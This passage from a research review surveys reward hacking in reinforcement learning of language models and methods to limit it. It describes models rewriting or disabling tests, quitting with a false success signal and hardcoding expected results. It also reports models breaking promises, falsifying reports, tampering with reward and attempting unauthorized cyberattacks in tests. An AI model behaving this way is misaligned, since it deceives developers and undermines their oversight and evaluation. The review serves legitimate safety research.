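Next, Khalifa and colleagues gave the six honest models supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The examples were 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, selected only for passing the test. About 1.2% of them (fewer than 200) were hacks, because o4-mini had sometimes rewritten the test when it couldn't find a solution. After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. But when they repeated the reinforcement learning, most of the models began hacking within about 100 steps. The hacking rate peaked at 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B hacked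 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever hacked, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

In the two models that had learned to hack without examples, hacking rose sharply when the true reward levelled off. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, the true reward fell as hacking rose, so these models stopped solving puzzles they had previously been able to solve.

The examples also influenced which hack a model used. Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen none, always changed the target, while Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B again, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, higher than in any other version of the experiment. Both runs had the same loophole and the same reinforcement learning, so the difference in this model came from fewer than 200 examples.

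A follow-up experiment varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Three small models began to hack earlier when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. Llama-3.2-3B ended up with a hacking rate of about 80% at every share. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at 19% when the share was 5%, below the 60% it had reached without any examples. The mostly honest examples may have reduced its hacking, even though some of them were hacks.

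*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary results from Anthropic in which training a model on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, but contained no examples of it, could raise or lower how often the model hacked.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta (2026) combined such documents with longer reinforcement learning in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on invented documents with facts about the software that runs the tests. One of its weaknesses is that a program can quit with a "success" signal before any test has failed. They then trained the models for 500 steps of GRPO on hard competition problems, with instructions that didn't mention hacking. The leaky test software determined the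 reward, and they used a stricter checker only for auditing. In all four models, the share of programs that passed the leaky tests rose above the share that passed the strict ones, mostly because of the known hacks. Even among the Qwen models' programs that passed the strict checker, most had the expected results written into them.

These models had a loophole, some knowledge of it and very hard problems all at once, so the experiment can't show which of the three mattered most. Countdown-Code provides better evidence that earlier data is a cause, but two of its eight models found a hack on their own, so earlier data doesn't explain every case.

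### What the instructions make of a hack

The same behaviour can be cheating or obedience depending on what the user asked for. In inoculation prompting, developers use this distinction by writing training prompts that ask for the hack, then leaving the request out when people use the model. They hope the model learns to hack only when asked. Anthropic describes a case in which researchers trained a model on examples of test hacking with prompts that requested it, and the model did not learn to hack.

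Khalifa and colleagues added a note to the prompt during reinforcement learning, explaining that the model could override the test. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked almost 100% of the time during training, but almost never after the note was removed. The optimization pressure strongly favoured hacking, yet the behaviour still depended on the note. The true reward dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

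Forbidding the hack during training works less well. In Countdown-Code, two prohibitions kept hacking below 20%, but the true reward collapsed to zero with the stricter one and settled near 40% with the milder one. Hu and colleagues at Meta ran another version of their experiment with instructions that described the hacks and ranged from requesting them to prohibiting them. Over 500 steps, the prohibitions delayed hacking and made it less common, but all four models still learned it. Requesting the hacks removes the conflict that a prohibition creates between the instructions and the reward for as long as hacks earn reward.

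Researchers have also tried to change what a model believes about hacking before it encounters a loophole. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The models then trained on ImpossibleBench's algorithmic problems, while a control group trained on a version without loopholes. Despite the documents, the models that learned to hack still misbehaved in other ways. A line in the prompt is evidently more effective at preventing this than a large set of documents, perhaps because the prompt is in the model's context when it hacks.

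Character training instead teaches the model that hacking is wrong. Developers write a document, often called a constitution, that describes how the model should behave, and train the model to follow it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. One of the five rules in their constitution was never to game an evaluation. They trained the model first on documents about the rules, then on example answers, and finally with reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether it had followed the rules.

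After training in coding environments that it could hack, the original gpt-oss-20b went from hacking 3% of ImpossibleBench's algorithmic problems to hacking 38%. Models that had first been character-trained also learned to hack, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution during this training didn't help. They still hacked less than the original model on short tasks that looked nothing like the coding environments, such as writing a thank-you note scored by counting grateful words. So some effects of the character training survived, but not on the kind of task where hacking had been rewarded.

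A companion experiment by Khursheed and colleagues shows more clearly how resistance wears off with more training. They rewarded the models for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of them and the character-trained models to 60%, but after 120 steps there was little difference between them. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm resisted for about as long, so the delay didn't come from that rule.

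### Faulty graders and production environments

Reward hacking can happen only if the proxy rewards something other than the intended task. Hacking in all of these experiments therefore required a faulty grader, and in most of them the researchers created or chose the fault. The faults in the environments that companies use to train their products are unintentional.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers audited their environments before training but still had to make 305 fixes in 114 code repositories during the run, as increasingly capable agents tried to maximize their reward. Several public environments leaked the answer. One named the hidden tests in its feedback, another kept the finished repair in its version history, and a third left reference solutions where the agent could read them. Others contained tasks that nobody could have done properly, such as problems with an empty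 description.

Fixing such flaws may reduce misbehaviour. In an assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic hypothesises that updated training environments led to an improvement. It adds that reducing hacking becomes harder as models advance.

Anthropic has run the two best-known studies of hacking in production environments. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. Models that discovered hacks later misbehaved in tests unrelated to the coding tasks, according to a summary in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute. Golechha and colleagues found some of the same effect outside production training. The Meta experiments took their design from the Anthropic study, including the three hacks and the two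 ways of telling a model about them, through the prompt or through documents.

In the follow-up, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (August 2026), Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that the company knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks and tampered with its own reward. It did this to get reward on the current task, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself or collect reward beyond that task. In Anthropic's studies, models that learned to hack generally also became less cooperative with oversight.

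Both studies are about the consequences of hacking. Anthropic made sure the models could hack and then looked at what else they did. Results from an Opus-sized model trained only on hackable environments are weak evidence of how much hacking the same number of steps would cause if one environment in a hundred had a flaw.

### When honest work pays too little

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tracked reward hacking from the first training step in two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. The models had to solve medium and hard programming problems. A program received a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though the prompt didn't encourage this.

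Both models went through three phases, and did so with each of five random seeds:

- In roughly the first 10 steps, they often rewrote the tests and usually failed anyway. The tests they wrote were real ones, which their own programs couldn't pass.
- Up to about step 25, they mostly went back to trying to solve the problems, but rarely succeeded.
- After that they returned to rewriting the tests, and now replaced them with statements that just print something and can't fail. This hack soon dominated.

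Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest solutions earned so little reward, and they tested this in two ways. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did. They also limited how many correct programs could count in each update, from 50 down to 10, and both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower.

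A simple calculation shows why this happens. Suppose that a model can only choose between hacking and honest work. Let $x$ be the share of attempts in which it hacks, $h$ the chance that a hack earns the reward, and $s$ the chance that an honest attempt does. With a learning rate of $\eta$, each step of basic reinforcement learning changes the log-odds of hacking, on average, by

$$\Delta \log\frac{x}{1-x} = 2\eta\,x(1-x)\,(h-s).$$

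The sign depends only on whether $h$ is larger than $s$. In the first phase the hacks failed, so $h$ was below $s$ and hacking declined. Once the models had found a hack that always worked, $h$ was close to 1, and hacking took over. Harder problems lower $s$, and Wu and Tang's limit on correct programs had a similar effect. The factor $x(1-x)$ is tiny while hacking is rare, so the increase is slow at first and then sudden. (The formula can't explain how the models came up with the better hack. Wu and Tang think that the honest attempts in between may have taught them what kind of code passes.)

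The learning rate and the number of training steps affect how quickly and how much the frequency of hacking changes, but not whether it rises or falls. If honest solutions receive more reward than hacks, more training of this kind makes hacking rarer.

Hacking can therefore displace honest solutions even on tasks a model could learn to do. Qwen2.5-7B could learn to solve about 78% of the Countdown puzzles, but rewriting the test works nearly every time, and hacking took over after the model was exposed to the contaminated examples. Khalifa and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty from the reward for each hack. Even the smallest penalty, which left a hack worth 0.75, kept hacking below 20%. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since 0.75 is slightly less than the 0.78 that honest work could eventually earn, although honest work must have earned less than that at the start of training.

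The formula leaves out an advantage that hacks have in real models. An honest solution usually works for only one problem, while a hack such as disabling the tests works for all of them. Each success with the hack can therefore make the model more likely to use it on other problems.

### More attempts and more steps

The experiments so far mostly kept the amount of reinforcement learning fixed. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) varied it. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on nearly a thousand LeetCode programming problems, in 325 training runs. The rewards were the same as in Wu and Tang's study. In one group of runs, the model could supply its own test function. In another, a program could earn the full reward by passing only the few example tests shown in the prompt. Deng and colleagues recorded when hacking began, defined as the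 first step in which at least half of the attempts were hacks.

They varied the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 64 and found that more attempts could make hacking start earlier. They explain that a larger group is more likely to contain a rare hack, which training then reinforces. If a model hacks once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 contains a hack 1.6% of the time and a group of 64 about 6.2% of the time. GRPO also gives a lone success a larger advantage in a larger group (7.9 with 64 attempts, compared with 3.9 with 16), although each attempt then counts for only a quarter as much in the average. Overall, if no honest attempt succeeds, the expected push towards the hack is about twice as strong with 64 attempts as with 16.

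Changing the learning rate also shifted the onset, but so did changes unrelated to optimization pressure, such as reordering the training problems. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that predicts the onset from a few small runs, and used it to choose four new orders for the same set of problems. With these orders, the model trained for 96.6% more steps on average before hacking began than with four ordinary orders. Its honest success rate before that point was also slightly higher. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the hard problems being grouped at the end, where few honest solutions compete with the hack.

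Frequent hacking before training didn't reliably lead to an early onset of hacking, and runs with identical settings could differ considerably. Deng and colleagues also found evidence that hacks spread between problems. In the runs with visible example tests, programs with the expected results written into them were rare at first but eventually became dominant. Reinforcing such a program on certain problems was particularly likely to increase hacking on others.

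Çağatan and Zhao concluded from their own training runs in grid worlds that reward hacking is a structural consequence of optimizing a proxy with a capable model, not an artifact of particular training choices. The results of Deng and colleagues suggest a weaker claim. Hacking took over under many different settings, but ordinary training choices strongly affected when it did, which can determine whether it happens at all in a run of fixed length. The models were small and the loophole was deliberate, so the exact step counts wouldn't carry over to larger systems.

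*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, provides evidence from a large model, OpenAI's o3. It measures reward-seeking, which is how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper compares four checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Reward-seeking is related to reward hacking but doesn't measure how often a model hacks, because a reward-seeking model may never hack if the grader rewards the right things.

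Their method is to give two copies of a checkpoint opposite beliefs. One copy trains on invented documents according to which the automated grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The other copy reads the reverse. If $f$ is the style, the measure is

$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} P(f \mid \text{grader prefers } f) - \operatorname{logit} P(f \mid \text{users prefer } f),$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues also replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership and with European law.

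The preference for the grader over each of the other authorities grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, on average across 14 coding evaluations. When the documents put two of the other authorities in conflict, the preference between them changed much less during training, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. The preference for the grader clearly grew in short Python tasks, but the results were mixed in a set of more realistic agentic tasks.

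The largest difference appeared in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate without any documents. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

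In another set of tests, designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints both reasoned openly about a grader in 30–32% of cases. The effect of the model's beliefs on its actions grew most clearly.

The o3 checkpoints do differ in optimization pressure, measured by how far training had progressed. Later checkpoints are also more capable and have seen more tasks, possibly including more faulty ones. Højmark and colleagues checked several alternative explanations for the trend, such as longer reasoning in later checkpoints, and found none that accounted for it. But they studied only one training run, and they acknowledge that others could turn out differently.

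They also applied their method to two models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the average preference for the grader's style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster. The same kind of training can therefore change one model far more than another, as it did in Countdown-Code.

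## Can a limit on how far the model may drift restore mild optimization?

The most direct way to restore mild optimization is to bring back the limit on how far the model may move from its reference policy, which reasoning training dropped. In some experiments, such limits reduce hacking with little loss in task performance. But the usual measure, KL divergence, is an average, so a policy can stay within the limit and still take rare, extreme actions far too often. The protection also depends on how well the reference policy behaves.

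The invented coding tasks show how much the reference policy matters. A policy that always passes honestly must diverge from the reference policy by at least 2.3 nats on the easier task and 9.2 on the hard one. A policy that always tampers must diverge by at least 6.9 nats on both. On the easier task, a limit of 3 nats therefore allows the policy that always passes honestly but rules out the one that always tampers. On the hard task, any limit loose enough to allow the honest policy also allows the tampering one.

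### Extreme scores at almost no cost

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the KL penalty can completely fail to protect against errors in a reward model. The proxy reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. The result depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. Their probability falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of wealth.

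Suppose that the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. Then for any average reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches that reward within the limit. To construct one, take the reference policy and raise the chance of an answer that scores above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward. If the reference policy gives such answers with probability $p(t)$, the divergence is roughly

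$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{p(t)}.$$

Let $p(t) = 1/t^3$ and $c = 10$. At $t = 1{,}000$, the policy gives an extreme answer 1% of the time and diverges by about 0.16 nats. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it gives one 0.001% of the time and diverges by only 0.0003 nats. The gain is at least 10 in both cases. In the second case, almost all of the policy's answers still come from the reference policy, so if the extreme scores come from errors, the true reward hardly changes. Kwa and his co-authors call this catastrophic Goodhart.

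With light tails, the same gain requires a large drift. If the proxy reward is normally distributed, raising its average by $c$ standard deviations takes at least $c^2/2$ nats of drift, or 50 nats for a gain of 10. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. They admit that the independence this positive result assumes probably doesn't hold in practice, while their negative result doesn't require it.

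A quantilizer doesn't escape the problem entirely. Kwa and colleagues analysed a policy that draws from the reference policy's answers but keeps only those with a proxy reward above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true reward returns to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises. Under these assumptions, a quantilizer with a very small $q$ would do only as well as its reference policy.

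The researchers tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using two open models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random tokens. The researchers then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take about 13 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

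So catastrophic Goodhart probably wasn't a danger for these reward models. But light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed, and later reward models may differ. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### What a pass-or-fail reward changes

A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, and a pass-or-fail reward is bounded. No answer can earn more than 1, so a policy can't get a high average from a few extreme answers. Kwa and colleagues describe a toy model in which an AI can change the quality of its answers, how often it hacks and how severe the hacks are. With a heavy-tailed reward, making the hacks more severe raises the reward with the least KL divergence. More severe hacks earn nothing extra under a pass-or-fail reward, so the AI has to hack more often, which takes more KL divergence.

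GRPO has a similar effect even when the reward has no maximum, because it rescales rewards within each group. In a group of 16 answers, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9.

This improves on a learned reward model, but limiting the reward doesn't limit the harm. A program that disables one test gets the same reward as one that also deletes a colleague's files. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about reasoning, noting that a grader that checks only results can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

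Coding rewards aren't always pass-or-fail, either. If a task rewards a program for its speed, and the model can interfere with the clock, the reward may have no natural maximum. Kwa's result could then apply again, at least to training methods that don't rescale the reward.

### When the reference policy only imitates people

The theory of quantilizers suggests using people as the reference policy, since they rarely do anything disastrous. But training needs a probability for every possible action, which people can't supply, so developers use a model that predicts what people would do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that this substitution can remove the protection that a human reference policy would give.

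An agent that stays close to a good imitation of people may not stay close to people. Suppose that people never take a certain action, but the predictor can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.1%. An agent that matches the predictor will take the action 0.1% of the time, so its KL divergence is zero from the predictor but infinite from people.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian reasoning. The predictor considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument has four steps:

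1. Take any hypothesis about how people act that fits everything the predictor has seen. Choose a simple event $E$ that has never happened.
2. Construct a variant in which people act as the hypothesis predicts until $E$ happens, and from then on do whatever earns the agent nearly the highest possible reward.
3. The variant's program is longer only by the instructions that describe $E$, the reward and the search for a good plan. If these take $\Delta$ bits, the variant starts with $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. As $E$ has never happened, no data can favour one over the other, and the ratio stays the same.
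4. The predictor must therefore give this change of behaviour a probability of about $2^{-\Delta}$. An agent that makes the change after $E$ diverges from the predictor by at most about $\Delta$ bits in total, however long it then goes on collecting reward.

More data about people hardly helps, because it can rule out only the variants for events that have already happened, and new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

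Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, and language models only loosely resemble it, so the researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. The proxy reward was a second model's score of how positive the student's replies sounded. A fixed penalty per token had worked badly because it either became irrelevant once the agent found a good strategy or stopped the agent from learning anything. The researchers instead built the agent so that its KL divergence from Mixtral over a whole conversation couldn't exceed a limit of 10 or 20 nats.

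With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. Both changes used KL divergence at the start of the conversation and almost none afterwards, as in the proof. With 10 nats, the agent attempted the same thing with moderate success. GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and preferred the untrained model to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

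A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. The agent had apparently moved further from people than from the model that imitates them. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was at least as common, even though the divergence per token was lower. A per-token limit is therefore a misleading measure of how much a model can change.

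The experiment supports the claim that simple behaviour requires little drift, even if no person would behave that way. It doesn't test the claim that the best strategies are simple. It was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found something similar in models that learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Under a tighter KL limit, the change in an answer's probability depended more on the answer's length. They suggest that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest features of its data. This is worrying for coding because many hacks are simple. For example, a program can quit with a "success" signal in one line, when an honest solution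 may take hundreds.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 10%, 5% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. Where the hypotheses differ, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a person for help.

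If the true description of people is in the set, the imitator never overestimates how likely people are to do something. The agent's divergence from people then can't exceed its divergence from the imitator, so limiting the second also limits the first. The designers can enlarge the set to make it as likely as they want that it contains the true description, but a larger set means more disagreement and more requests for help. These requests become rarer over time. An earlier result by Cohen shows that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum, even over an unlimited period.

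Nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no experimental results for it. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because all of its members might overlook the same possibility. They also expect the method to hold back an agent that could outperform people. Coding tasks provide some support for asking for help, since GPT-5 cheated much less on ImpossibleBench when it could flag a task for human attention.

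### A measure that punishes large ratios

Another possibility is to keep the reference policy and change the measure. The chi-squared divergence averages how many times as likely each action has become, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = E_{a \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - 1\right].$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so even a huge ratio can add little to it. The policy from the discussion of quantilizers that raises the chance of a disaster from one in a million to one in a hundred has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. Its chi-squared divergence is about 100, almost the same as that of a 0.01-quantilizer, which is $1/q - 1 = 99$.

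A limit on the chi-squared divergence also limits how often the policy can do anything that the reference policy rarely does. For any set of actions $A$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\pi(A) \leq \sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)\,(1 + \chi^2)}.$$

Suppose the switch to reward-seeking in Cohen's argument takes 20 bits to describe, so the reference policy switches about once in a million times. The table compares three limits, each just loose enough to allow a 0.01-quantilizer.

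| Limit | Highest possible chance of the switch |
|---|---|
| No action more than 100 times as likely | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | 1% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 38% |

The chi-squared limit is weaker than the quantilizer's cap but much stronger than the KL limit. It also prevents catastrophic Goodhart if the proxy reward has finite variance $\sigma^2$ under the reference policy, because the average proxy reward can then rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In the earlier example with $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the policy has a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

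Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a guarantee for the true reward. They call a reward a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy. Let $r > 0$ be this correlation, and let $G_{\text{proxy}}$ and $G_{\text{true}}$ be the policy's gains over the reference policy, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. Then

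$$G_{\text{true}} \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The true reward is guaranteed to rise if the proxy reward rises by more than the square-root term. The weaker the correlation, the less the policy can move before the guarantee becomes useless.

The guarantee would work on the easier coding task but not on the hard one. If the true reward is +1 for an honest pass, −1 for tampering and 0 for a failure, its correlation with passing the tests is 0.98 on the easier task and −0.82 on the hard one. Passing the tests isn't even a proxy on the hard task by this definition, because most of the reference policy's passes come from tampering.

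Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two divergences in five environments, and the table shows the true reward in four of them. The chi-squared limit applies to the agent's occupancy measure, which is how often it ends up in each situation and takes each action there. The KL limit applies only to its choice of action in each situation, as in ordinary RLHF. For single chatbot answers, there is no difference between limiting the occupancy measure and limiting the choice of action.

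| Environment | Reference policy | No limit | KL, actions | Chi-squared, occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Both limits prevented the collapse that occurred without them. In RLHF, the chi-squared limit was only slightly better than the KL limit, though its results varied less between runs. The largest difference was in insulin dosing, where slightly smaller doses at each step eventually led to very unhealthy glucose levels. A KL limit on occupancy also did well there (−48.9), so most of the improvement came from measuring where the agent ended up. This matters for software agents, whose small deviations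 can also accumulate over many steps.

These figures are the best case for every method, because they come from the setting of the limit that gave the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the setting this way, though the chi-squared limit did work over a wider range of settings. Occupancy is also hard to measure, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to estimate it. None of the five environments involved writing code.

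### Long answers and averaging

A penalty on a model's average divergence from a teacher model may not prevent one very unlikely step in a long answer if the rest of the text is close to what the teacher would write. Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, studied this problem in small models that learn to reason under the supervision of a larger teacher. In one example, a model trained with GRPO incorrectly calculated 4.7619 and then rounded it to the correct answer, 5.

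Zimmer and colleagues instead require the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens under the teacher to stay below a limit $d$ at every point in the answer. An answer that exceeds the limit at any point gets a large negative reward, which ordinary text later in the answer can't undo. On maths and code, they report about as many correct final answers as with pure reinforcement learning, far fewer violations of the limit, and the highest rate of sound reasoning among the methods they compared.

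The protection is weaker late in an answer, because ordinary text can leave some of the allowed drift unused, and a later violation can then use it. The proof allows token number $k$ to drift by as much as $k \cdot d$. With $d = 0.5$ nats, this is 5 nats for the tenth token but 500 for the thousandth. An agent that works normally for an hour and then tampers with the tests could stay within the limit. The method also needs a teacher that reasons well and doesn't hack, which is easier to find for a small model than for the most capable one.

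### Restoring the penalty when the grader is weak

Developers dropped the KL penalty, arguing that when answers are checked there is no reward model to exploit. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested this argument fairly directly in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The grader was either a program that compared the final answer with the correct one or a small language model that saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy on new problems.

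| Training | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, model as judge | 1.5B, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No limit | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the reliable program, the KL penalty reduced accuracy in the smaller model and made almost no difference in the larger one, so dropping it was reasonable. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy collapsed to 1.9% without the penalty, far below where it had started, but the penalty prevented the collapse. Models fooled the judge by adding brackets and invented HTML tags. Unit tests fall between these graders in reliability, since they are harder to fool than a small language model but often incomplete.

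The last row shows the method that Ackermann and colleagues propose. They suspect that many hacks are sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change to an answer, such as an extra tag, changes its score a lot without changing its quality. The gradient of the expected reward $J$ measures how strongly it responds to small changes in the model's parameters. Gradient regularization subtracts its squared length from the objective:

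$$E_\pi[R] - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2.$$

This steers training towards flat regions, where the proxy should be more accurate, and doesn't limit how far the model may move. It needs no clean reference run and little extra computation. But developers have to choose $\gamma$, and the theory behind the method assumes continuous actions, while text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a hack that forms a flat peak, though they knew of no such case. Rewriting a test file might be such a hack, since many versions of it work equally well.

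Their results also suggest that something besides distance from the starting model matters. On a summarization task, they reset the reference policy at regular intervals, as DeepSeek had done. In theory, splitting training into $i$ periods this way is equivalent to dividing the penalty's weight by $i$, which loosens the limit. Yet in a model with a billion parameters, the resets raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62% to 78%, a gain that weakening the penalty alone didn't achieve. The researchers attribute the difference to flatter regions that training reaches when it continues after the reward has stopped rising.

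### Limiting the direction of the updates

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tested gradient regularization by training a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems whose prompts contained a deliberate, exploitable shortcut. They measured the true reward without the shortcut. All runs had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, the same as DeepSeek's. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy reward still reached about 0.9 within 50 steps.

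| Training | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.000 |
| Trusted-direction projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted-direction projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted-direction projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

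A penalty this weak evidently gave no lasting protection, and gradient regularization only delayed the collapse. The third method, trusted-direction projection, limits the directions in which training may change the model. It starts with a short period of supervised training on clean data, then uses a standard matrix decomposition to find the main directions in which this training changed the model's weights. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each update that lies in those directions.

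The idea came from comparing the main direction of change at steps 20 and 80. In a clean run, the similarity between the two was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In a run that learned to hack, it was about 0.2 lower.

The true reward in the table held up well, but the paper reports that the versions with 5 and 10 directions stayed free of hacking only until step 200. If the stated batch size counts individual answers, two passes through the data take about 190 steps, so the table may stop just before these versions begin to hack. The version with one direction didn't reach the same level of hacking within 400 steps. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it covers one model and one loophole.

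This method needs a clean reference run, which is easy to arrange for maths problems with known solutions. For a long programming task, the developer would need examples known to be free of hacks, and in Countdown-Code fewer than 200 hacks among more than 15,000 examples were enough to cause problems later. A developer who could reliably remove every hack from the examples might also be able to improve the grader.

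### A penalty tied to the model's usual character

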